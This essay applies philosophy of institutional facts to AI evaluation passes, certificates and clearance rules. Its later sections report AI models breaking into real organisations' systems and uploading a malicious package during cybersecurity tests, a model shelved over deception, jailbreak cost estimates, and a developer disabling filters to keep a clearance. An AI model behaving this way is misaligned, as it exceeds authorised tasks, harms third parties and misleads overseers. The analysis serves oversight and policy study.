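The United States has a similar designation with far less legal force. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to build classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, then determines the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline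 for this definition.

The designation mainly allows the developer to enter a voluntary arrangement. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for releasing models. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that cooperates fully has no legal claim to anything in return.

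This fits poorly with Searle's later claim that every institutional fact carries deontic powers. Being a "covered frontier model" looks like an institutional fact, since a model can't be one without an official threshold. Yet the label doesn't change what the developer is allowed to do.

The best reply on his behalf is that the powers belong to officials. The order gives the decision to the NSA director, so another agency's tests would not settle it. It also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Those are duties of a sort, though a hospital could not enforce them in court. A developer that refused to take part might lose goodwill in Washington but would not break any obligation under the order.

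### How California weakened its certificate

California nearly gave AI certificates much greater legal force. Its SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. The successive drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show that legislators replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI and then removed most of the certificate's legal effect. The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026.

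In the first AI version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and decertified any that stopped meeting their requirements. The effect a certificate would have had in a lawsuit against the developer changed from draft to draft.

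Suppose an AI system that controls factory machinery makes an error and injures a worker, who sues the developer. The system had a valid certificate at the time.

- Under the earliest AI draft, the certificate was an "affirmative defense to liability". The developer could defeat the claim by proving that the system was certified, even if the worker had good evidence of carelessness.
- A later draft made it a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. The court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, and the worker would have to produce evidence that it had not.
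- Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can consider it along with everything else.

The first two drafts have nearly the same X, a certificate that was valid when the injury happened, but very different Ys. An affirmative defence would have prevented the worker from winning, whereas the presumption would only have made winning harder. Studying the tests behind a certificate would not show which of these effects it had.

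The enacted clause may add very little, because American courts already tend to treat a company's compliance with industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. The clause also doesn't specify which side the audit helps. If the developer had ignored the auditor's warning about the control software, the worker's lawyers would presumably be the ones to cite the audit.

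In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the relevant fact is that somebody performed an audit in line with a standard identified under the law. The text does not mention passing the audit. Legislators also changed what the audits examine. A late draft defined a "covered AI audit" as one that checks whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, the audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. A developer could have excellent procedures and a model that still behaves badly, so a good result on this kind of audit is weaker evidence about the model than a good result would have been under the earlier definition.

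The law does create one new status, for auditors. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Unlike some drafts, the final law takes effect even if the legislature does not enact AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors.

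Nobody has to hire one of these organisations, or have an audit at all, before developing or releasing a model in California. The agency must also post a prominent statement that publishing its criteria does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. Legislators seem to have wanted to stop people treating an audit as the kind of "trusted vendor" stamp that Raconteur saw in the AI Security Institute's tests.

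### Companies that set their own standards

The big developers also have internal standards, for which the company itself writes the rule, runs or commissions the tests and announces the verdict. X is the results the company's policy requires, Y is being cleared for release, and C is the company. The verdict can have large effects even though the company is judging itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described problems with deception and with staying inside authorised tasks. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, but the company evidently treated the test results as a verdict and stopped the launch.

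This is a single case, and a company can have several reasons for delaying a product. Still, it counts against the view that internal evaluations are only for show, and it shows that a status can guide people's behaviour without any law behind it, as the crumbled wall did in Searle's parable. But the internal verdict gives outsiders no power. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, a customer could not have sued simply because the company had missed its own standard.

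California has narrowed that gap a little. SB 813's preamble summarises an earlier state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers of advanced models to write, publish and implement a safety framework. Because they must implement it, the state has an interest in whether they follow their own rules. Each company still chooses most of those rules and can change them.

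In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its announcement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

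A threshold like this is the reverse of a pass, since reaching it is a reason for more caution. The X-term also differs from a test score, because nobody can check from transcripts whether a company expects its research to accelerate. An outside evaluator could dispute the forecast, but only the company's expectation counts under the policy, and no result from a current model could show that the company doesn't hold it.

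A company that misleads investors in a securities filing can be liable to them, so Anthropic's announcement in such a filing exposed it to legal claims that a blog post might not have. But those claims come from securities law, which protects people who buy shares, not people whom an AI system might harm.

### Which passes carry real power

Set out in Searle's form, the schemes look like this:

| Scheme | X | Y | C | Who may or must do what |
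|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, outside assessment | A notified body finds that a high-risk system meets the requirements | Certified | The EU, once the requirements apply | The provider may sell; the body must act if the system stops complying |
| EU, self-assessment | The provider finds that its own system meets them | Declared in conformity | The same, for most Annex III uses | The provider may sell, and takes responsibility |
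| EU, general-purpose models | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so classed as a systemic risk | The EU, since August 2025 | The provider must notify the Commission and manage the risks |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability above a classified level | Covered frontier model | The US government and developers that volunteer | Officials have tasks; developers have no new duties |
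| SB 813 | An audit in line with an identified standard | Relevant evidence | Californian lawsuits over harm from AI | Either side may point to the audit; the court weighs it |
| Company standard | Results that satisfy the company's policy | Cleared for release | The company | Staff may go ahead with the launch |

The EU certificate will be the strongest of these passes once the requirements apply. A provider that needs one cannot lawfully sell without it, and another body decides whether to grant or withdraw it. Self-assessment gives the same right to sell, but the provider confers the status on itself. The main burden is the responsibility the provider takes on by signing, and how much that deters a careless provider will depend on how often inspectors check.

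A Californian audit is at most a weak pass. A developer can show it to a court, but the court can disregard it. A company's own clearance is weak in law but can be decisive in practice, as OpenAI's shelved model shows. Neither the federal designation nor the reports that METR and the UK's AI Security Institute publish give developers legal powers, although either could if a customer wrote it into a contract.

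None of the laws in the table requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to pass a safety evaluation before release. The heaviest legal consequence now in force comes from the EU's compute threshold, which involves no safety test. This affects what a developer could gain by gaming an evaluation. A company that needs a European certificate for its face-recognition system will soon be unable to sell that product anywhere in the EU if it fails. A chatbot developer in California has less at stake legally, and would mainly be protecting its reputation, its launch date and one piece of evidence in a future lawsuit.

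## Does a pass depend on acceptance or on the test result?

CE marks would have no effect if every regulator, court and customer in Europe stopped honouring them. This might suggest that a pass is valid because a community accepts it, and that test results matter only because they help to persuade people. Searle seems to encourage this view at the start of his 1995 book, where he writes of "things that exist only because we believe them to exist". If passes are among those things, a model has passed as soon as everybody thinks it has.

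Searle did not mean that, and he used banknotes to explain why.

### The banknote under the floor

A dollar bill that slips off the printing press into a crack in the floor is still money, even if nobody ever spends it, sees it or thinks about it. If a counterfeit is so good that nobody ever detects it, everyone who handles it mistakes it for money.

In Searle's explanation, people accept a type of thing as money, here the bills that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues. They do not have to accept each token, or particular bill, so they can all be wrong about a token, though not about the type. Similarly, a particular tool can belong to its type even if nobody has ever used it, as *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* points out.

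Some institutions do depend on people accepting each case. There is no official definition of a cocktail party, and Searle thinks a gathering is one only if people regard it as one. A pass can work either way. If a buyer skims a test report and decides that the model "did fine", the pass is something like a cocktail party, and the developer has no rule to appeal to if the buyer has second thoughts. Under a written standard, a pass is more like a banknote. The invented country clears a model if it complies with fewer than 1 per cent of 2,000 harmful requests, and people there only have to accept that rule, not each pass.

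The wording of the rule then determines whether a model can pass without anyone noticing, and whether everyone can be wrong about a pass. Suppose the rule clears any model that scores below 1 per cent in the official test. If the grading software finishes on Friday night and nobody opens the file until Monday, a model that scored 0.7 per cent is cleared all weekend, just as the bill in the crack is money. If another model complied 41 times but an official swaps the digits and announces 14, that model is not cleared, no matter how many hospitals buy it.

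Suppose the rule instead clears any model that the designated body *finds* to have scored below 1 per cent. The models and their replies are the same, but the first model now has to wait until Monday, and the official's slip now clears the second, at least until somebody corrects it.

EU law already presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold, whether or not anyone has recognized that it does. A developer that had lost count of its compute could therefore own a model covered by this presumption without knowing it.

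### The forger in Albania

In a published exchange with Searle in 2003, Barry Smith argued that cases like the trusted counterfeit were a serious problem for Searle's theory. He imagined an Italian forger who floods Albania with fake dollars. The notes count as dollars there, but an American bank would refuse them. If the bank is right because it sees the notes for what they really are, then being a dollar is different from counting as one, and "counts as" doesn't explain what makes a note a dollar.

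In Smith's other example, someone murders a homeowner, hides her body and alters the property records, and everybody comes to believe that the killer owns the house. Smith concludes that the killer counts as the owner but is not the owner.

Searle replied that anyone who calls a note counterfeit is still relying on what people count as a dollar. People have "preferred criteria" for dollars, including who printed them, and these override what people do when the two conflict. On this view, examining the paper could not reveal that the Albanian notes were fake unless people accepted some rule about which paper is money.

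I think this reply succeeds, but it applies acceptance to the criteria for a genuine banknote, not to each note. Using a note no longer makes it genuine, so a community can accept the criteria and still be wrong about every note it uses. In the same way, a whole industry could rely on a clearance that a model never received.

The reply doesn't help when people disagree about the criteria themselves. Smith asked what makes the American bank's view outrank the Albanian one. If the answer is a further rule that people accept, the same question arises about that rule. Searle said he was describing the structure of such disputes, and he left resolving them to judges and lawyers, or in the end to armies and political movements.

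### Grounds and anchors

In *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, the philosopher Brian Epstein uses kosher food to explain the distinction between grounds and anchors from his 2015 book *The Ant Trap*. A piece of meat is kosher because it does not come from a pig and the butcher slaughtered the animal in the prescribed way. Epstein calls these facts the grounds. The clergy's declarations make those the conditions for being kosher, and he calls these declarations the anchors. If God's decree set the conditions instead, the anchor is different but the grounds are the same.

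Francesco Guala applies the distinction to Searle's example of money in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, using a banknote he calls Billy. The fact that Billy is money is grounded in its having been issued by the Bureau. Collective acceptance anchors the rule that bills issued by the Bureau count as money.

In the invented country, the model's score of 14 out of 2,000 (0.7 per cent) in the official test grounds its clearance, and acceptance of the 1 per cent rule anchors it. A model with the same score has no clearance in a country without the rule, and a model that scored 3 per cent has none even in a country that fully accepts the rule.

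The distinction is useful when people argue about a particular case. Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, imagines a judge at the war crimes trial of the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić. The defence might dispute the grounds by saying that he did not order the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. Or it might dispute the conditions for a war crime by saying that a soldier who follows orders does not commit one. To settle the second dispute, the judge has to ask what set those conditions, and the answer will involve customs, treaties and earlier cases as well as statutes.

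A developer whose model failed with 22 compliant replies could argue in the same ways. It could say that the evaluators miscounted, or that the eight replies that opened with a refusal don't meet the rule's definition of compliance. If the rule doesn't define compliance, the developer could point out that the designated body has always marked such replies as refusals. Counting the transcripts again would settle only the first argument.

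The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer denies that grounding and anchoring are separate relations. In his view, the treaties are part of what grounds the fact that Mladić is a war criminal. Epstein replies that someone could be a war criminal even in a world without the treaties, so the treaties cannot be among the grounds. Regulators do not need to settle this dispute, because on both views a clearance depends on the rule as well as the test result.

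Epstein's disagreement with Searle has more practical importance. Searle thinks that only collective acceptance of a rule can anchor it. Epstein thinks that anchors are of many kinds and that those of American law include the passing of statutes, judges' interpretations and the written legal code. He suspects that the anchors of some rules include no collective attitudes at all.

### Repeal, distrust and a rival rule

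Suppose the country repeals its 1 per cent rule in June. It is still true that the model passed in March, just as it would be if the clearance had expired. Searle makes the same point about the New York Yankees, who won the 1998 World Series and will always be its winners. The terms of the repeal determine what the developer may do in July. If the new law just drops the requirement, every developer may sell, so the clearance no longer permits anything that other developers can't do, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

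It is harder to say what would have been true if the country had never adopted the rule. Guala noticed that such claims have two readings, and Epstein agrees. For example, the claim that Genghis Khan would have been a war criminal without the Geneva Convention is true if we judge his actions by the standards people have now, but false if we judge them by the standards people would have had without the convention.

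A pass is harder to carry over to circumstances where nobody had accepted the rule. People can commit atrocities without a treaty, but the 1 per cent rule requires a test by a designated body, and that body would not have existed without the rule. A university could have run the same 2,000 requests, and someone could then say that the model *would have* passed, but not that it did. Acceptance therefore both anchors the rule and gives the testing body the status that the rule requires.

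Suppose the rule stays but the public stops trusting it. A newspaper shows that several cleared models give out nerve-agent recipes, and most people tell pollsters that clearance means nothing. If developers still apply for clearance, hospitals still require it and inspectors still leave cleared models alone, then on Searle's account people still accept the rule. They are like a tenant who thinks all landlords are thieves but still pays the rent. Clearance no longer reassures the public, but it still carries the same legal rights.

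If hospitals and inspectors ignore the statute too, Searle's and Epstein's accounts seem to give different answers. On Searle's account, a status lasts only as long as people recognise it. Epstein can say that the statute has not been repealed and still anchors something, and courts in English-speaking countries do not usually treat a statute as repealed just because nobody has used it for years. A developer could sue an inspector who had stopped a sale, and might win.

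Searle has a good answer, though. People still accept that what the legislature enacts is law, and this acceptance covers forgotten statutes, just as accepting a type of banknote covers the bill in the crack. On that answer, however, hardly anyone needs to accept the 1 per cent rule itself, or even have heard of it.

Finally, suppose a neighbouring country sets its limit at 0.5 per cent. The same model, with the same 14 compliant replies, is cleared in one country and barred in the other. There is no contradiction, because each rule applies only in its own country. The case is harder if two bodies in one country both claim the sole right to clear models and disagree about this one. That would be more like Smith's example of land that India and China both claim. More testing would not help, because the bodies may already agree about the score.

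### Facts that nobody has noticed

The philosopher Amie Thomasson points out that some social facts hold even though nobody accepts, believes or notices them. An economy can be in recession before anyone knows it, and could be even if nobody had the concept of a recession.

Searle later answered that a recession is a systematic consequence of institutional facts, such as purchases and wages, and is not a status. Nobody has new rights or duties merely because there is a recession. This seems right, but it means people who accept an institution can be badly wrong about how it is working.

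Suppose the share of models that pass the 2,000-request test rises from 40 to 95 per cent over three years, while the models people use comply with harmful requests as often as before. Buyers can now learn much less from a pass than they could before. No official declared this change and nobody agreed to it, and a statistician may be the first to discover it. Every clearance issued in those years could still be valid under the rule.

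### What exactly has passed?

Smith also objected that many statuses, not only money in bank accounts, have no physical X. A debt, for example, can exist without any record, and an IOU is only a record of it.

In Smith's best example, the owner of a painting met three members of the Lucca family in a room in Amsterdam a hundred years ago. Ninety years later the painting turned up in the family's cellars in Genoa, and after a ten-year investigation the family received documents showing that it was theirs. If they own it now, they also owned it during the ninety years when there were no documents to base their ownership on.

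Searle conceded the point about bank money but not the general objection. In his view, an X may be needed to create a status but not to maintain it. Someone who makes a promise on Tuesday is still bound by it on Friday, even though the spoken words no longer exist.

This works well if a clearance is the developer's permission to sell, because the permission lasts long after the test is over. But the permission has to apply to a particular product, and with AI it is hard to say what that product is. It usually combines the model's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and the developer can change any of these quickly.

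Suppose the weights on their own would comply with 140 of the 2,000 requests, and a filter stops 126 of those replies. The product complies 14 times and passes. If the developer later switches off the filter to save money, the compliance rate rises from 0.7 to 7 per cent, although the weights are the same.

The rule could attach the clearance to the weights, which are easy to identify because any two copies can be compared number by number, but in this example the weights alone would have failed. It could attach the clearance to the exact combination that the evaluators tested. Then changing even a comma in the system prompt would void the clearance, and business customers who write their own prompts would never have a cleared product. Or it could attach the clearance to the product's name, which is what most buyers see, but the name can stay the same even if the whole system changes.

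Searle would probably say that looking for the right object is a mistake, because a thing has a status under some description. He told Smith that when he is alone in his room, the room contains a citizen, a state employee, a licensed driver and a taxpayer, but only one object. This is a good answer to the metaphysical question, but somebody still has to write the description, for example "version 3.1 with filter B or a stricter one". The EU's test of "substantial modification" is an attempt at this, but people will argue about which changes are substantial.

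Searle's remarks on driving licences suggest what a clearance should cover. Whether a state such as California uses a multiple-choice test is a matter of convention. But a licence is supposed to rest on an actual ability to drive, and Searle calls this "the whole purpose" of the rule. By the same reasoning, a clearance should cover whatever produces the low rate of harmful replies, which in the example means the weights and the filter together. If the law leaves out the filter, the developer can switch it off and keep a valid clearance without the low rate it is supposed to rest on.

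### Whose acceptance counts?

Searle usually says that "we" accept an institution. For AI evaluations, "we" could be regulators, developers, buyers or the public, and they may not agree.

For a pass with legal force, officials' acceptance matters most. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a legal system can exist if its officials accept the basic rules for identifying law and ordinary people generally obey, even if the public doesn't share the officials' attitude. A proposal by ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, follows this pattern. The federal government would set binding safety standards, drawing on industry practice and independent experts. Government examiners would check that developers followed the standards, and accredited private verifiers might eventually help, but the government would keep the final say on whether a developer had met its obligations.

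Groups other than the regulator can create their own statuses. If hospitals agree to buy only models that have passed a certain test, passing it matters commercially, whatever the regulator thinks. Developers can hold each other to a shared standard for a while, though each has a reason to abandon it when its own model fails. The public has less direct power over any single pass, but it can vote for politicians who will change the rule.

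A standard published in July 2026 does not yet have the collective acceptance that Searle's account requires for an institutional fact. The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, written by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sets out the attacks that an advanced model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI based it entirely on defences that some developers already use. Its tests cover all the safeguards around a model, including filters, monitors and the model's own training to refuse.

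FAR.AI took known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards, broke them into parts and recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. It called an attack "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons, and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every area FAR.AI tested cost $58. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

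These results do not depend on anyone accepting the standard, but the benefits of meeting it do. FAR.AI itself says that clearing the bar "does not certify a model as secure", and it deliberately held back some attacks. It considers a failure more informative, because failing shows that a model is vulnerable to techniques its competitors already defend against. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI, which would give developers that meet it a chance at public contracts. It also suggests that governments could use the standard to decide which models need more testing, which would mainly bring extra scrutiny to developers that don't meet it.

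There are few signs of acceptance so far. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a paper on evidence for the EU's code of practice, cites FAR.AI's technical report, but citing a standard does not amount to adopting it. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

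Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, uses a different measure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. In November 2026 its figures for chemical weapons were 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. A model that gave way to scattered attacks, none of which worked reliably, could score poorly on Gray Swan's measure and still have no universal jailbreak on FAR.AI's. A contract that required "independently tested safeguards" would therefore have to specify the measure. It would also have to specify the version, because FAR.AI plans to raise its standard as attacks and defences improve.

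This standard also gives some support to Epstein's view that acceptance is not the only anchor. FAR.AI set the conditions by looking at what developers had already deployed, so the conditions depend partly on industry practice. If the leading companies improve their defences, the next version can be stricter.

Suppose a hundred hospitals' purchasing contracts required models to meet version 1.0. Developers would have to meet it to sell to those hospitals, even though FAR.AI had certified nothing. But the hospitals could not make it illegal to sell other buyers a model that fell short, and their contracts would not make Grok 4.5 any harder to break.

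## Can an official verdict of "passed" be wrong?

If the invented country clears any model that its designated body *finds* to be under the 1 per cent limit, an official who announces 14 harmful replies when there were 41 still clears the model, though by mistake. The developer may sell it and inspectors must leave it alone, but anyone who counts the harmful replies in the transcripts can see that the official was wrong.

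### An announcement that does two jobs

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Searle borrows an example from Anscombe to explain how words can fail to match the world. A man walks round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists should be identical when they leave. If both lists say "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his list by crossing out "bacon", but the husband can't fix his mistake by changing his.

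Statements are like the detective's list, which should match what the husband buys, while orders and promises are like the husband's list, which his purchases should match. A Declaration such as "You're fired" is unlike either, because the boss has no earlier fact to get right and saying the words fires the employee.

An umpire who calls a runner out can be wrong about the facts, because either the fielder tagged the runner off base or he didn't. But the call is also a Declaration, and if it survives any appeal, the runner is out in the game, whatever happened at the base. A judge's "guilty" works the same way. These are assertive declarations, which Searle called "representative declarations" in 1975. He thought institutions need them because arguments about the facts have to end before anyone can take the next step, such as releasing the prisoner or sending him to jail. Similarly, an AI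 developer with a launch date needs someone to decide whether its system has passed.

J. L. Austin, whose classification Searle was revising, had a broader category called verdictives, which deliver a finding, "official or unofficial", based on evidence or reasons. METR's published observations about a model would count, and so would a university group's tally of harmful replies. Austin put decisions that something is to be so in a separate category, exercitives. Searle complained that Austin's categories overlapped, and a clearance seems to belong in both, since it is both a judgement about the score and a decision about what the developer may do.

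Searle also noticed that umpires and judges can lie when they give their rulings, whereas someone who declares war or nominates a candidate cannot lie in doing so. A legislature that sets the limit at 1 per cent may be foolish, but it isn't lying. The official who announces 14 is lying if she knows that the count was 41, but her announcement still clears the model.

### Final but not infallible

Someone might reply that it makes no sense to call the announcement wrong if nobody can overturn it. People make the same argument about supreme courts when they say that the law is whatever the judges say it is. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law*, Hart answers them by imagining a game.

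People play many games without an official scorer, applying the scoring rule themselves and mostly agreeing. If they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final, they get quicker decisions, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. He may make an honest mistake, be drunk or cheat, and record a run when the batsman never moved. The players can set up appeals, but somebody has to make the final decision, and that person can be wrong too.

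In June 2010 the Detroit baseball pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game when the umpire, Jim Joyce, called a runner safe at first base. Replays showed that the runner was out. Joyce admitted his mistake that night, but the league let the call stand, and Galarraga still has no perfect game in the records. Joyce had something to apologise for because his call was supposed to match what had happened at first base.

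Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. He says people might enjoy playing it if the scorer were fairly consistent, but it would be a different game. A player who announced the score could only be guessing what the scorer would say. In an ordinary game, the player applies the same rule as the scorer but has no authority. A university group that counts 41 harmful replies is also applying the official rule without authority. It isn't trying to predict the official figure, which it may already know is 14.

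The scoring rule doesn't have to be precise everywhere. Hart thought that rules have vague edges, where officials must choose, and a core of settled meaning, which they are not free to ignore. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out, he accepts that judges have real discretion and denies only that this turns the law into scorer's discretion. If the 1 per cent rule doesn't define compliance, a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives half the recipe is at the vague edge, while a complete recipe with no refusal falls within the settled core.

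A few bad rulings don't stop a match from being cricket. But if they become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, either the players stop accepting his rulings or they are now playing a different game. Hart doesn't say how many bad rulings this takes, and probably couldn't.

Rechecking old clearances would provide some evidence of whether the tester is making mistakes or deciding for itself what "cleared" means. If an auditor rechecks 100 clearances and finds that 2 of the models were over the limit, the country has a fallible tester, but if 45 were over and nobody in authority objects, "cleared" has come to mean roughly what the tester wants it to mean. The lack of objection matters as much as the number of errors, because on Hart's account a rule for officials exists only if they generally follow it and most of them treat departures from it as wrong.

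### Which game is AI certification?

The EU's scheme for high-risk systems is meant to work like an ordinary game, in that the requirements exist before the assessment. A notified body's certificate is not final, since the provider can appeal against a decision and the body must act if the system stops complying. (Withdrawing a certificate because the provider lied to get it raises separate problems.) But the requirements leave a lot undefined. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and without a finished technical standard an assessor has to decide what is appropriate.

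A company that judges its own models is harder to classify, because it writes the rule, applies it and can change it before the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. Such a change may well be an improvement, but it makes verdicts from before and after it harder to compare. Hart's test is whether people inside the company treat the current rule as binding on them, as OpenAI apparently did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

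A threshold that depends on what the company expects comes closest to scorer's discretion, because Anthropic could hardly be wrong about whether it expects its research to accelerate, even if it is badly wrong about how fast that will happen.

At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for certification that is proportionate to the risks "as we see it". In *Safe, as They See It*, Brinsa (2026) objects that whoever counts as "we" will decide which reading of the evidence becomes the certificate. He wants independent assessment under criteria published in advance, at least whenever a system becomes much more autonomous.

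In Hart's terms, Brinsa is asking for a scoring rule. That request seems right, although Hassabis may only have meant that the criteria should keep up with the evidence. Criteria fixed today could be useless for next year's models. A certification body can revise its criteria and still play an ordinary game, as long as it publishes the new version before it scores the next model.

### Valid and justified

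The mistakes so far have been about the rule. A verdict can also follow the rule perfectly and still mislead everyone about the danger. Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, separates two ways of defending an institutional fact, which help explain how this can happen.

To *validate* an institutional fact is to point to other institutional facts. Barack Obama could command the US Army because he was president. He was president because the electoral college had voted for him and he had taken the oath. Those acts counted because of the Constitution, and the Constitution counted because state conventions had ratified it under a procedure it lays down itself, which makes the reasoning circular. People escape the circle by appealing to something they believe is true whatever the rules are, as the Declaration of Independence does with its "self-evident" truths. Flynn calls this *justifying*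 the fact.

A clearance in the invented country is easy to validate. The developer may sell the model because the designated body cleared it, and the body had the authority to do so because a minister had designated it under a statute. This validation involves no facts about nerve agents. The justification for the clearance is that models scoring below 1 per cent do little harm once the public is using them, and no statute can make that true.

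An AI evaluator's job differs here from an umpire's. Flynn treats the call of a strike as an assertive declaration inside the game, because the rules of baseball define a strike. If the strike zone is too large, the game may be duller, but nobody has made a mistake about the world outside baseball. A country that sets its limit at 1 per cent because it thinks this will keep people safe can be wrong about whether it will.

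The justification doesn't determine the details. Someone can believe that dangerous models should stay off the market without believing that the threshold must be 1 per cent or that the test must use 2,000 requests. Flynn allows for this. Americans' belief in government by the people didn't require them to ratify their Constitution through state conventions, so somebody had to design a procedure.

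She also thinks that a status that rests on a claim about the world becomes precarious once enough people stop believing the claim. She cites Václav Havel's description of Communist Czechoslovakia, where people kept repeating slogans they knew to be false. If she is right, a clearance that hospitals still require but nobody trusts is valid for now but unlikely to last.

That may be too optimistic. Her main examples are kings, popes and human rights, which probably depend more on belief than a purchasing rule does. Plenty of compliance paperwork stays in use for years after everyone has stopped believing in it.

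### Compliant and still a risk

EU legislators expected some AI systems to meet every requirement of the AI Act and still be dangerous. Article 82, titled "Compliant AI systems which present a risk", covers these systems.

Suppose a high-risk system ranks emergency calls by urgency, and it meets all the requirements. Then a new virus appears whose early symptoms are mild, and the system keeps putting infected callers at the back of the queue. The procedure would run as follows:

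1. The Portuguese regulator, say, evaluates the system and consults the national authority responsible for fundamental rights. It finds that the system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health.
2. It requires the company responsible to remove the risk without undue delay, and it may set a deadline.
3. The provider has to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, including those outside Portugal.
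4. Portugal immediately tells the Commission and the other member states which system it is, where it came from, what the risk is, and what measures Portugal has taken and for how long.
5. The Commission consults the countries and companies involved, decides whether the Portuguese measures were justified, and proposes others if necessary. It then sends its decision to those countries and companies and informs the remaining member states.

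The risk can also be to fundamental rights or another public interest, so a system that injures nobody can still fall under the article.

None of these steps depends on finding that the provider broke the rules or that the original assessment was careless. The provider has to fix the system even if its status is entirely valid. The regulator's finding of a risk is also an official verdict and could be wrong, which is presumably why the Commission reviews it.

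### How Anthropic reread its own incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment, which gave them access.

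Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. On this reading, the test was more at fault than the models, because the models believed everything was a simulation when they attacked real targets.

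According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August the company no longer thought the problems were only operational. In September it reversed its July interpretation, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could do harm. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

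In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

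The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence against accepting the model's stated belief without question.

The July reading was a wrong belief, or at least one Anthropic no longer holds, rather than a wrong status. The statement didn't grant or remove any permissions, so Anthropic could correct it as the detective corrects his list.

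Anthropic's decisions to release Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, two of the models involved, did confer a status. The September findings don't show that either release broke the company's rules. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Even if every test result had been accurate, the company would still have been wrong about how its models behave. In Flynn's terms, the releases may have been valid, but their justification was weaker than Anthropic thought.

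How much weaker depends on whether the company was clearing the model with or without filters. The tests ran without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic ships with its products, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Anyone who thought Mythos 5 could be trusted without filters was wrong, but it may be true that a filtered product would not attack strangers' computers.

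Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Evaluators disagree about how to interpret the newer models' better results.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Outside evaluators can question a company's account too. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR reviewed that part of the report in November, after also reading a private version.

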